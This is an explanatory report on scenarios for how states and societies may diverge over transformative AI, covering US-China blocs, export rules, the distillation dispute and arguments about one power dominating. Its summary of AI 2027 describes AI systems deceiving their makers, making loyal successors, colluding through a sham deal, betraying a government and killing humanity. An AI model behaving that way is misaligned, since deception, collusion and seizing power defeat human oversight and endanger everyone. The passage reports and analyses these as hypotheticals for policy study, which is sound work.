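# How States and Societies May Diverge in Their Responses to Transformative AI: Scenarios and Drivers

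## What divergent responses to AI are, and how scenarios of them are built

Divergent responses to artificial intelligence (AI) are lasting differences in how countries, and groups within them, develop, use, restrict or govern the technology. A few countries host the companies that build the most capable systems, many more buy from those companies, and some have little access to advanced AI. Countries also differ in what they fear, what their institutions can manage, and how much of their economy AI could disrupt. Researchers who study divergence mostly worry about AI powerful enough to shift wealth and military strength between states. If AI proved to be only a modest convenience, these differences would matter little outside the technology industry. Nobody has yet lived through a shift of that kind, so researchers do much of their work with scenarios.

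### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies, armies and states about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities rather than its effects. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. A general system might be only partly used for years because firms were slow to adopt it and regulators were cautious, while a narrower one that was very good at breaking into computers might upset the military balance.

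Researchers disagree on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, even within RAND. RAND Europe (2025) defines it as matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work, a considerably lower bar than doing so at any intellectual task. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use a similar economic definition and show how much forecasts can depend on the definition chosen. In a survey of AI researchers they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

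Definitions also affect what people want governments to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI in which participants recommended responses for the US government. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who believed AGI would reward whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response that would have cut short the government's usual procedures. If people in the same exercises can disagree like this, two governments watching the same company announcement probably can too. Shared definitions would help only partly, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often still disagree about timing and risk.

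Four more terms concern the ingredients of AI and who can get them.

- Compute is the computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Analysts measure the compute behind a training run in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts the largest run of 2024 at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ of them.
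- A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time.
- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take it back afterwards.
- Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related services to other countries.

Open weights and export controls tend to have opposite effects on how widely AI spreads. Weights are software, so a model spreads easily once its owner releases it, whereas limits on chips can keep development concentrated. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States cannot maintain those limits alone, because firms in allied countries control parts of the chip supply chain.

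### Two levels of fragmentation

Fragmentation means lasting, incompatible differences in how states or groups develop, use, restrict or govern AI. Between states, it might be two sets of chips, models and rules that do not work together. Inside a state, it might be a divide between people who hand much of their work and private life to AI and people who want nothing to do with it.

What happens at one level can affect the other. In one scenario from the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), populist parties campaign against AI, and this opposition deters some organisations from adopting it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a collection of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a movement of "AI-refusers" that begins as a small niche and ends up influencing policy debates in Europe. A country's foreign policy on AI may therefore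 depend on the outcome of its domestic debates.

Countries can have different AI policies without open rivalry. If one country bans AI from marking school exams and its neighbour allows it, neither threatens the other. Rivalry starts when a government treats another country's progress as a danger and tries to get ahead of it or slow it down. Rivals may even have almost identical policies. For example, two governments competing for the lead in AI may both loosen safety rules at home and spend heavily on military AI.

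The Government Office for Science combines differences in regulation and conflict between states in a single five-point scale of "global cooperation". At the bottom, rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict and disrupts supply chains. At the top, states share governance standards, although they still compete strategically and militarise AI. A world in which countries regulate AI quite differently but trade peacefully is hard to place on this scale. That seems a real gap, since countries already do this with medicines and food.

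### Why scenarios are not forecasts

A scenario is a worked-out story about one way the future could go, given certain assumptions. Its writers don't claim that it will happen, whereas a forecast gives a date or a probability for some event, which people can eventually check. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out of its work, and expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each one seriously on its own terms.

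A scenario can be useful to an official even without a probability. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan. Defence planners disagree about how likely such a crisis is but prepare for it anyway, choosing contingencies that are plausible, would matter a great deal and need preparation. A probability alone can also be unhelpful, because an official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns very little about whether anything she does would change that chance.

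The forecasts are shaky in any case. Forecasters of AGI have no settled questions against which to check their record, and developers' models often max out leading benchmarks within two years of release. Even so, Sarma and colleagues do not throw forecasts away. They think trends in compute and investment carry real information, and that planners should use forecasts to decide which scenarios to write. (Large language models did the primary drafting of their report, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it, as they disclose at the start.)

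The drawback of scenarios is that, unlike forecasts, they can't be scored against what happens, because they don't claim to predict it. Readers have to judge the assumptions instead, so it matters a lot whether a scenario states them.

### RAND's eight futures

RAND began with a simpler scheme. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sorted futures by who controls the development of AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations that make a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and firms. The 2025 report considers both who controls AI and who gains.

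Its authors drew on assumption-based planning, a method RAND had developed by the early 1990s. A planner using it lists the assumptions under a plan, looks for the ones that might fail, and picks "signposts", observable events that would warn of the failure. Pavel and colleagues applied this to imagined worlds. They took it as given that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and then went through four steps:

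1. They reviewed the academic literature on AI, security and geopolitics. Because they found the field short of theory, they added statements from industry, journalists and technologists.
2. They drafted scenarios around the outcomes with the greatest impact, including unlikely ones.
3. They interviewed 26 people, among them AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, to test the drafts and collect further ideas.
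4. They revised the drafts and arrived at eight scenarios.

The first axis of the resulting grid is the centralisation of AGI development, meaning whether one actor leads or several race closely. High costs favour centralisation, and export controls can too. A technical breakthrough that made training cheap would work against it. The second axis is the geopolitical outcome. Interviewees disliked a plain choice between America winning and America losing, so this axis has four end states: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

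| Geopolitical outcome | Several actors race (decentralised) | One actor leads (centralised) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI empowers the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| AGI empowers US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| AGI weakens both | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

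Each scenario has a short story and a discussion of the assumptions that would have to hold for it to come true. The discussion is more useful because planners can learn from it what to watch. For instance, the scenario in which democracies lead assumes that being ahead technically brings geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues say this is unclear, because a country that follows quickly might get the benefits too.

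The axes are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. If training becomes cheap, more actors can build AGI, and it is harder for any one of them to dominate. Influence also runs the other way, since governments help determine how centralised development is when they restrict chips or share research.

The grid has a strong American slant, which is reasonable given its audience but affects what it can show. It counts "Cold War 2" as a gain for US adversaries, even though the two sides end up roughly level, because the United States starts out ahead. More seriously, it has no separate column for an end state in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over everyone else, which may well be the outcome that matters most to a government in Jakarta or Brasília. Pavel and colleagues mention this fifth end state but treat it within the first two outcomes, because they say such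 a change usually favours one side.

Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios more for their impact than their probability, so the grid is a poor guide to what will probably happen. Two of the eight cells end in a halt to AGI development, but this does not mean a halt has a one-in-four chance. The interviewees were mainly AI experts, and the team warns that the scenarios may therefore lean towards technical factors and reflect the experts' blind spots. Interviewing more diplomats or trade unionists might have produced different axes.

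### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

From August 2024 to April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios in nearly the opposite order to RAND, which fixed a set of end states and asked what could lead to each. The Centre started with conditions and wrote forwards, year by year.

Its team listed 25 parameters that could alter major decisions about AI. They then cut the list to nine, trying to keep ones that did not simply cause or follow from each other. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no statement with a stated threshold. Five concern the technology and its developers: whether AI agents can do ordinary office work, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, whether developers can keep very capable systems to their intended goals, and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. The remaining four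 bear more directly on how states might diverge:

- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- The US and Chinese governments have both launched very large projects (more than $10 billion of investment, for example, or nationalisation) to beat the other to a decisive advantage.
- The weights of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are public.
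- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding framework that restricts the development of the most powerful models.

Nine yes-or-no statements give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. The team removed combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, a procedure known as morphological analysis, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It then took the drafts to 20 outside experts, excluding people with direct industry ties.

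The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Some experts argued for a long, tense but peaceful standoff instead, so the team wrote both endings.

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five published scenarios, each with two endings, by two variables. The first is speed. Either AI-automated research drives rapid progress towards fully autonomous general agents, or progress levels off and narrower systems become dominant. The second is concentration, which ranges from a single dominant developer to many competing ones. Özcan and colleagues caution that these variables lack precise definitions and that each scenario's position is approximate.

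The team's assumptions about training compute roughly rank the scenarios by how fast AI advances. In "Plateau", where AI hits technical limits, the compute used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The initial factor is 3 in "Big AI", where a handful of companies dominate, 3.25 in both "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race", and 3.5 in "Take-off", where AI speeds up AI research. Growth slows over time in all five scenarios.

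"Diplomacy" and "Arms Race" begin at the same speed and differ mainly in whether the United States and China cooperate. Neither of the two axes measures this cooperation, although it is arguably the most important variable for understanding divergence. Readers can find it only in the nine parameters.

The team discarded combinations that had powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It says it did this because misuse matters more for policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. The scenarios therefore make open models look worse than the team's own beliefs would justify.

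The Centre for Future Generations also dismissed as unrealistic an arms race without AI that automates AI research. In the Government Office for Science's "Open Frontier" scenario, by contrast, geopolitical conflict slows AI progress by disrupting supply chains and making compute scarce. It seems safer to assume that such conflict can arise without automated AI research. The United States was restricting chip sales to China well before AI could do much research, although those restrictions fall short of the huge rival state projects the Centre had in mind.

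Scenarios that include dates also become outdated quickly. The Centre's cutoff was April 2025, and in its "Plateau" scenario, general-purpose agents still get sidetracked in early 2026 and progress flattens further by the end of that year. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was citing measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which frontier models completed software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. A plateau could still come. In both of the Government Office for Science's slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028.

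Divisions inside societies get the least attention in all of this work. Pavel and colleagues organise their grid around states. The Centre for Future Generations included public backlash on its long list, defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut AI progress down. It dropped backlash from the final nine because it considered it a cause further upstream. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its main uncertainties do not focus explicitly on social effects. Refusers and populists appear in the scenarios, but mostly as background.

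Writers hold five broad views of where divergence leads. Some expect two rival blocs, with the United States and China each tying other states to its technology and rules. Others think one power will get far enough ahead to set the terms for everyone else. More hopeful writers expect states to agree on common governance, perhaps after an accident frightens them into it. Others expect many countries to take their own approaches, including middle powers, which have substantial economic or diplomatic influence but no leading frontier developer. And some think the main split will be within societies, between people who embrace AI and people who refuse it or lose out from it.

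## The view that the world will split into two rival blocs

People who expect two rival blocs think that other states will align with either the United States or China and that switching sides will get harder over time.

The best argument for this view assumes only that the American and Chinese governments both think AI will decide which of them is stronger, and that neither trusts the other with a lead. (President Trump has said, according to Business Standard, that "whoever wins AI, wins".) Even if neither is especially aggressive, each then has a reason to keep chips, models and customers away from its rival, and many of these are in third countries. A Malaysian data centre full of American chips adds to American or Chinese strength depending on who rents it, so the American government will want a say in who does. Most third countries can't avoid this pressure by building their own systems.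 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, suggests that perhaps only the United States and China can build the very largest models. If both powers push other states to choose, and those states can't do without advanced AI, most will probably end up on one side or the other.

### The security dilemma

Much of this view is an application of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when states can't tell whether others are preparing to attack or to defend themselves.

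AI makes it very hard to tell defence from attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner patch their own systems or break into someone else's. From the outside, a data centre training a model for drug discovery looks much like one training a model for cyberwarfare. It is less clear whether AI gives attackers the advantage. Pavel and colleagues at RAND assume in one scenario that AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, which favours attackers, and in another that attack and defence keep pace.

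The dispute over chips fits the pattern quite well. American officials restrict sales because they fear what China's armed forces could do with advanced AI. Chinese officials see a stronger country trying to hold theirs back, so they support domestic chipmakers, while Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. American officials see the rentals as evasion and tighten the restrictions, and everyone involved can sincerely describe their own actions as defensive.

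This may not be a true security dilemma, though. The theory assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe, in which case reassurance could help. If either side mainly wants to dominate, its rival is right to be afraid. Beijing accuses Washington of pursuing an AI monopoly, implying that American motives aren't defensive. Blocs could form in either case, but diplomacy is much more likely to succeed if the fear is mistaken.

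### How a bloc would form

The security dilemma explains why two states might compete, but not why others would line up behind them. For that, the argument needs a series of further steps:

1. A few suppliers control things that everyone wants. Britain and Germany have large economies and capable armed forces but no frontier models of their own. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think such countries' access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".
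2. The suppliers make access conditional on alignment. A government that joins the wrong organisation, or lets the wrong customers use its data centres, may get fewer chips or get them later. Governments may also align for fear of being left out. President Marcos of the Philippines gave roughly this reason for backing the American-led group, as Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026) records. He wants his country to help decide where AI goes rather than only buy it.
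3. Customers build on what they get. Universities teach the supplier's tools, firms write software for its chips, and regulators copy its standards. AidData, an American research lab, has counted at least 77 low- and middle-income countries in which China has provided grants or loans for activities that use or enable AI.
4. Leaving becomes expensive. Even China's own developers find it hard to change suppliers. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group who spoke to VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. A health ministry with a dozen programmers would presumably find a switch much harder.

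Concentrated supply and conditional access are already visible. Lock-in is mostly a prediction, because few governments have relied on advanced AI for long enough to learn how hard it would be to leave. It is also more likely with chips than with models. A company that uses a model over the internet can often switch to a competitor's fairly quickly, whereas a government that has filled a data centre with one firm's chips has already paid for them.

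### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

By late 2026 each power had its own group. The US State Department launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) describes the coalition's purpose as securing the supply chains behind AI, including critical minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure. It had 26 signatories by November 2026, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

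On 15 November ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats economic security as fundamental to national security. ABP Live's *Pax-Silica* lists the signatories as the United States, Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia. Several contribute something the others lack. For example, Japan makes chipmaking equipment, South Korea dominates advanced memory and Australia has minerals. In return, members hope for technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a secure place in the supply chain.

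China's group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and gives the agreement's stated aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The number of signatories later rose to 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Members plan to exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education projects. Iran joined in August. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*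 reports that Iranian delegates called for affordable access to computing power and models at the first summit, in Beijing.

Neither group is much like a military alliance. Pax Silica rests on a non-binding political declaration. WAICO has a formal founding agreement, but nothing in the aims that Xinhua reports would stop a member from buying American chips. The groups also differ in focus, with Pax Silica mainly about supply chains and WAICO about governance and development. A country can join both, as Kazakhstan has.

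The strongest evidence for blocs is that Washington objects to its partners working on competing projects. According to Business Standard, the State Department has said it won't treat a country as a trusted member of Pax Silica if that country is "substantively engaging" in projects that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The word "substantively" presumably allows a government to attend WAICO's meetings if it doesn't do much there. But the statement still makes trusted membership depend on alignment with Washington, as the theory of bloc formation predicts.

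China's public position is the opposite. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, attributes the contrast to the fact that Washington already has a powerful network of allies, while Beijing has to win over other countries to build one. If he is right, China's openness is partly tactical and might not outlast its need for members. For now, though, one club is fairly exclusive and the other is open, so they are not quite two rival blocs.

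### The dispute over distillation

The rivals also disagree about whether Chinese developers have been copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Beijing rejects the charge of large-scale distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's architecture.

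Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Both accusers sell competing products, but they can also see their own usage records, which nobody else can. García-Herrero points out that distillation leaves almost no trace, so accusations and denials are both hard to check. The dispute is therefore likely to cause lasting mistrust. American officials who believe the accusations will think that selling China access to a model gives part of the model away, and Chinese officials who don't believe them will see a pretext for another restriction.

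If the accusations are true, cutting off distillation would hurt Chinese developers fairly soon. Chan told VOA that a cutoff would mainly affect post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, and so would slow interim releases. The large pretraining runs that give a flagship model its basic abilities depend more on computing power, which the United States restricted further in November.

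### The chip rules of November 2026

The new restrictions closed a gap that had been open for about three years. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries for companies with headquarters in China. It did not spell out whether a data centre elsewhere could rent computing time to those companies. Many did, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

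The bureau released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) set out its main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or 21 other listed countries, or from Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.
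- Chips already in place can also need a licence if a data centre later starts renting them to such companies.
- Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever will use them. Chips for companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements.
- The United States may impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

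The threshold is low compared with the size of the clusters that train frontier models, so the rule covers far more than the largest training runs. The rule is also a fairly direct attempt to shape what third countries do, because it requires their data centres to check who ultimately owns each customer.

The rule doesn't follow the line between the two groups, however. It covers Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which belong to WAICO, but also Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, which signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the rule came out. The Emirates have an exception for preapproved entities, while Israel's chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The bureau seems to have sorted countries by the risk that chips would leak from them, not by loyalty. A bloc leader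 that treats its partners like this gives them a reason to keep other options open. But the exemption for American companies makes them the easiest route to American chips, which could deepen dependence more than a ban would.

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. China could retaliate seriously, since it is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. But it also had a reason to wait. On 18 November, Trump arrived in Shenzhen for a summit with Xi that was notably warm and included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes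 García-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, as warning that new controls on rare earths would wreck the two countries' trade truce, which is due for renewal by 10 January 2027.

She also thinks divisions inside the Trump administration are driving the latest curbs. Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly told Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that the rule was hasty and driven by domestic pressure and struggles between departments. The Treasury and the National Security Council did direct the drafting, although the Commerce Department normally handles export controls. If they are right, the rule is weaker evidence of a settled American strategy than it looks, and different officials might loosen it.

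Nothing up to early December suggested that they would. On 1 December the bureau issued guidance that gives some data centre operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to keep serving Chinese companies. The bureau will decide case by case. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had already said that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

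The effects on Chinese developers are still uncertain. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule and that the rule could push it into 2027. The model was originally due in November, so the rule probably doesn't fully explain the delay. Moonshot is more exposed. A person familiar with its operations said the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

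### "Cold War 2" and AI 2027

In RAND's "Cold War 2" scenario, the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI systems, even though each tries to deny the other research and resources. Both then try to lock other countries into their own AGI through investment, infrastructure projects and partnerships. Autonomous drones, ships and submarines add to the danger around Taiwan and the South China Sea, where a miscalculation could start a war. The rivals' safety standards diverge, and they have few opportunities to coordinate on accidents or misuse. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more transparency and unofficial talks between experts could lower the risk.

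The scenario requires AGI to be cheap enough for China to match the United States despite export controls, but too expensive for anyone else to do so. If costs fell far enough, customers could build AGI themselves and the blocs would lose their hold over them. If American controls were effective enough, China would fall behind, leaving one dominant power. The November rule separates the two camps, but it also pushes towards this second outcome. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027.

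*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a much more detailed story about the same rivalry. In it, export controls leave China short of chips, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government pools its leading developers and much of its computing power in one national effort. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American model. AI systems soon take over most AI research. By October 2027 there is evidence that the newest American system is deceiving its makers, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to go on using it. The story then splits:

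- In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. The American AI designs a successor that is loyal to itself. It strikes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the AI that results kills humanity in 2030.
- In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts the suspect system off, brings in outside researchers and builds a more transparent successor. The United States stays ahead and its AI negotiates with China's, which secretly betrays the Chinese government. The world ends up under a government that the United States effectively controls.

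Some of *AI 2027* has held up well. Chips are China's main constraint, and American developers accuse Chinese ones of taking their models' capabilities. But the accusations of 2026 are about distillation, which needs only a model's outputs, rather than stolen weights. China's leading developers were also still separate companies in December 2026, with different chips and problems. *AI 2027* also says little about third countries, which Washington and Beijing have spent much of 2026 competing for.

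In both endings of *AI 2027*, AI improves so fast that the rivalry is over within a few years and a single power, human or artificial, is in charge. The scenario therefore supports the view that the United States and China will race, but not that a divided world would last. Lasting blocs are more plausible if progress is slower, because customers have time to become dependent on one side and neither leader can overwhelm the other.

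### Whether software would leak between the blocs

García-Herrero agrees that the powers are building rival blocs but doubts that they can separate completely. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but they can't do this with open-weight models. Keeping those models out of a country would mean policing every developer and business in it. Distillation also transfers capabilities between blocs, even when a company keeps its weights secret. She therefore expects an asymmetric split, in which hardware is divided but software still spreads from one bloc to the other.

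Saudi Arabia already draws on both American and Chinese technology. The Saudi company Humain has launched a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model, and the country has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing capacity. Japan is closely aligned with the United States on chips and security, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, expects it to accept cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses.

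People who expect blocs can reasonably reply that software needs hardware. Running a capable model for millions of users takes a great many chips, so whoever controls the chips still has leverage over countries that use free models. Chinese developers could also stop releasing weights, and they will have less to release if they lose computing power. A government could use purchasing rules to keep foreign models out of its army, ministries, banks and power grid, where dependence matters most, without policing every laptop. The blocs of the first Cold War were never sealed either, as the Soviet Union bought large amounts of American grain.

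I think this reply would work for military systems and the most advanced models, but it gives up a good deal elsewhere.

If shops, schools and small firms on both sides use whichever model is cheapest, the split would affect states' most sensitive systems but not most people's everyday use of AI.

The restrictions on selling AI chips to China also have gaps, some of which the US government created. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025. Between then and May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The same committee said that Alibaba and ByteDance had contributed to feedback on the conditions for the H200 sales. American chip companies want Chinese customers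 and Chinese developers still want American chips, so keeping two blocs fully separate would require both governments to keep overruling their own companies for years.

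## The view that one power will pull ahead and set the terms

Two blocs can last only if their leaders are roughly equal in strength, and some writers doubt that the United States and China will stay that way. They expect AI to give the leader such a large advantage that one side wins and sets the terms for everyone else. States might still disagree about AI, but most could no longer do much to act on their views. The winner could be a government, a company or even an AI system.

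### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. That agency must be able to stop any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

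Conquest is only one way to form a singleton. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another. A singleton could let its inhabitants live in very different ways, as a liberal democracy does. It could also solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity or its successors will eventually form one, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. He sets no date, so his argument offers little evidence on whether AI will bring one about soon.

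A decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom discusses in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the relevant chapter, gives his standard as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How much that takes depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. North Korea can threaten terrible damage with its nuclear weapons, but it can't make South Koreans obey its laws.

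The United States in the 1990s was far stronger than any other state, but it met neither definition because Russia could have destroyed it. A leading AI power might well be in a similar position, able to get its way on most issues but unable to compel a nuclear-armed rival.

### The argument that a small lead grows

The case for one dominant power has four steps:

1. AI becomes good enough to do AI research, so whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest.
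2. A lead of a few months therefore widens.
3. The leader turns better AI into wealth and weapons.
4. Rivals find that they can't resist and accept the leader's terms.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made a widely read version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript from June 2024. He thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. It would then speed up AI research, leading to vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to the *summary of Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also claimed that such AI could compress a century of discoveries into a decade and that a lead of even months could give a country an overwhelming military advantage, according to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*. In his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner warned that China was still in the race and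 that the survival of the free world was at stake. He wanted the US government to take over the leading AI laboratories.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis. He had a financial interest in other people believing it, though that doesn't make it wrong.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, rejects a race for monopoly but accepts much of the reasoning behind it. The first step in that reasoning is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research with full autonomy. In the paper's illustration, a developer builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold,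 a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

### A worked example

If capability, on some scale, doubles every 4 months for both sides and the leader is 4 months ahead, the leader's capability is twice the follower's.

Now suppose that AI-run research cuts the leader's doubling time to 2 months for a year, while the follower's stays at 4. The leader doubles six times, gaining a factor of 64, while the follower doubles three times, gaining a factor of 8. The ratio between them grows from 2 to 16 (2 × 64 ÷ 8). The leader's 4-month lead has grown to 16 months, the time the follower would need at its own pace to reach the leader's new level.

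If the ratio of leader to follower starts at R₀ and their doubling times are *a* and *b* months, the ratio after *t* months is R₀ × 2^(t/a − t/b).

The result depends heavily on the follower's pace staying the same. If the follower instead gets the same boost 4 months later, when it reaches the capability at which the leader got it, it doubles five times in the year and the final ratio is only 4. The follower is still exactly 4 months behind, but those months now represent a larger difference in capability. A constant delay can therefore still be dangerous. Bostrom makes much the same point; in Grace's summary, a project that starts its rapid growth just after the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

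These ratios do not measure power. A model that can complete software tasks that are 16 times as long does not give its owner 16 times as many ships or 16 times as much influence in a negotiation. The ratios also depend on the test, since the same lead looks larger on a test where scores double quickly than on one where they double slowly.

The formula also becomes unrealistic when applied over long periods. With the tenfold speed-up of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would put the leader ahead by a factor of more than 250 million after one year. A shortage of chips, electricity or good ideas would presumably slow the leader well before that.

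### How large leads are and how they leak

The first step of the argument has begun to happen, at least at one developer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans still supervised the work.

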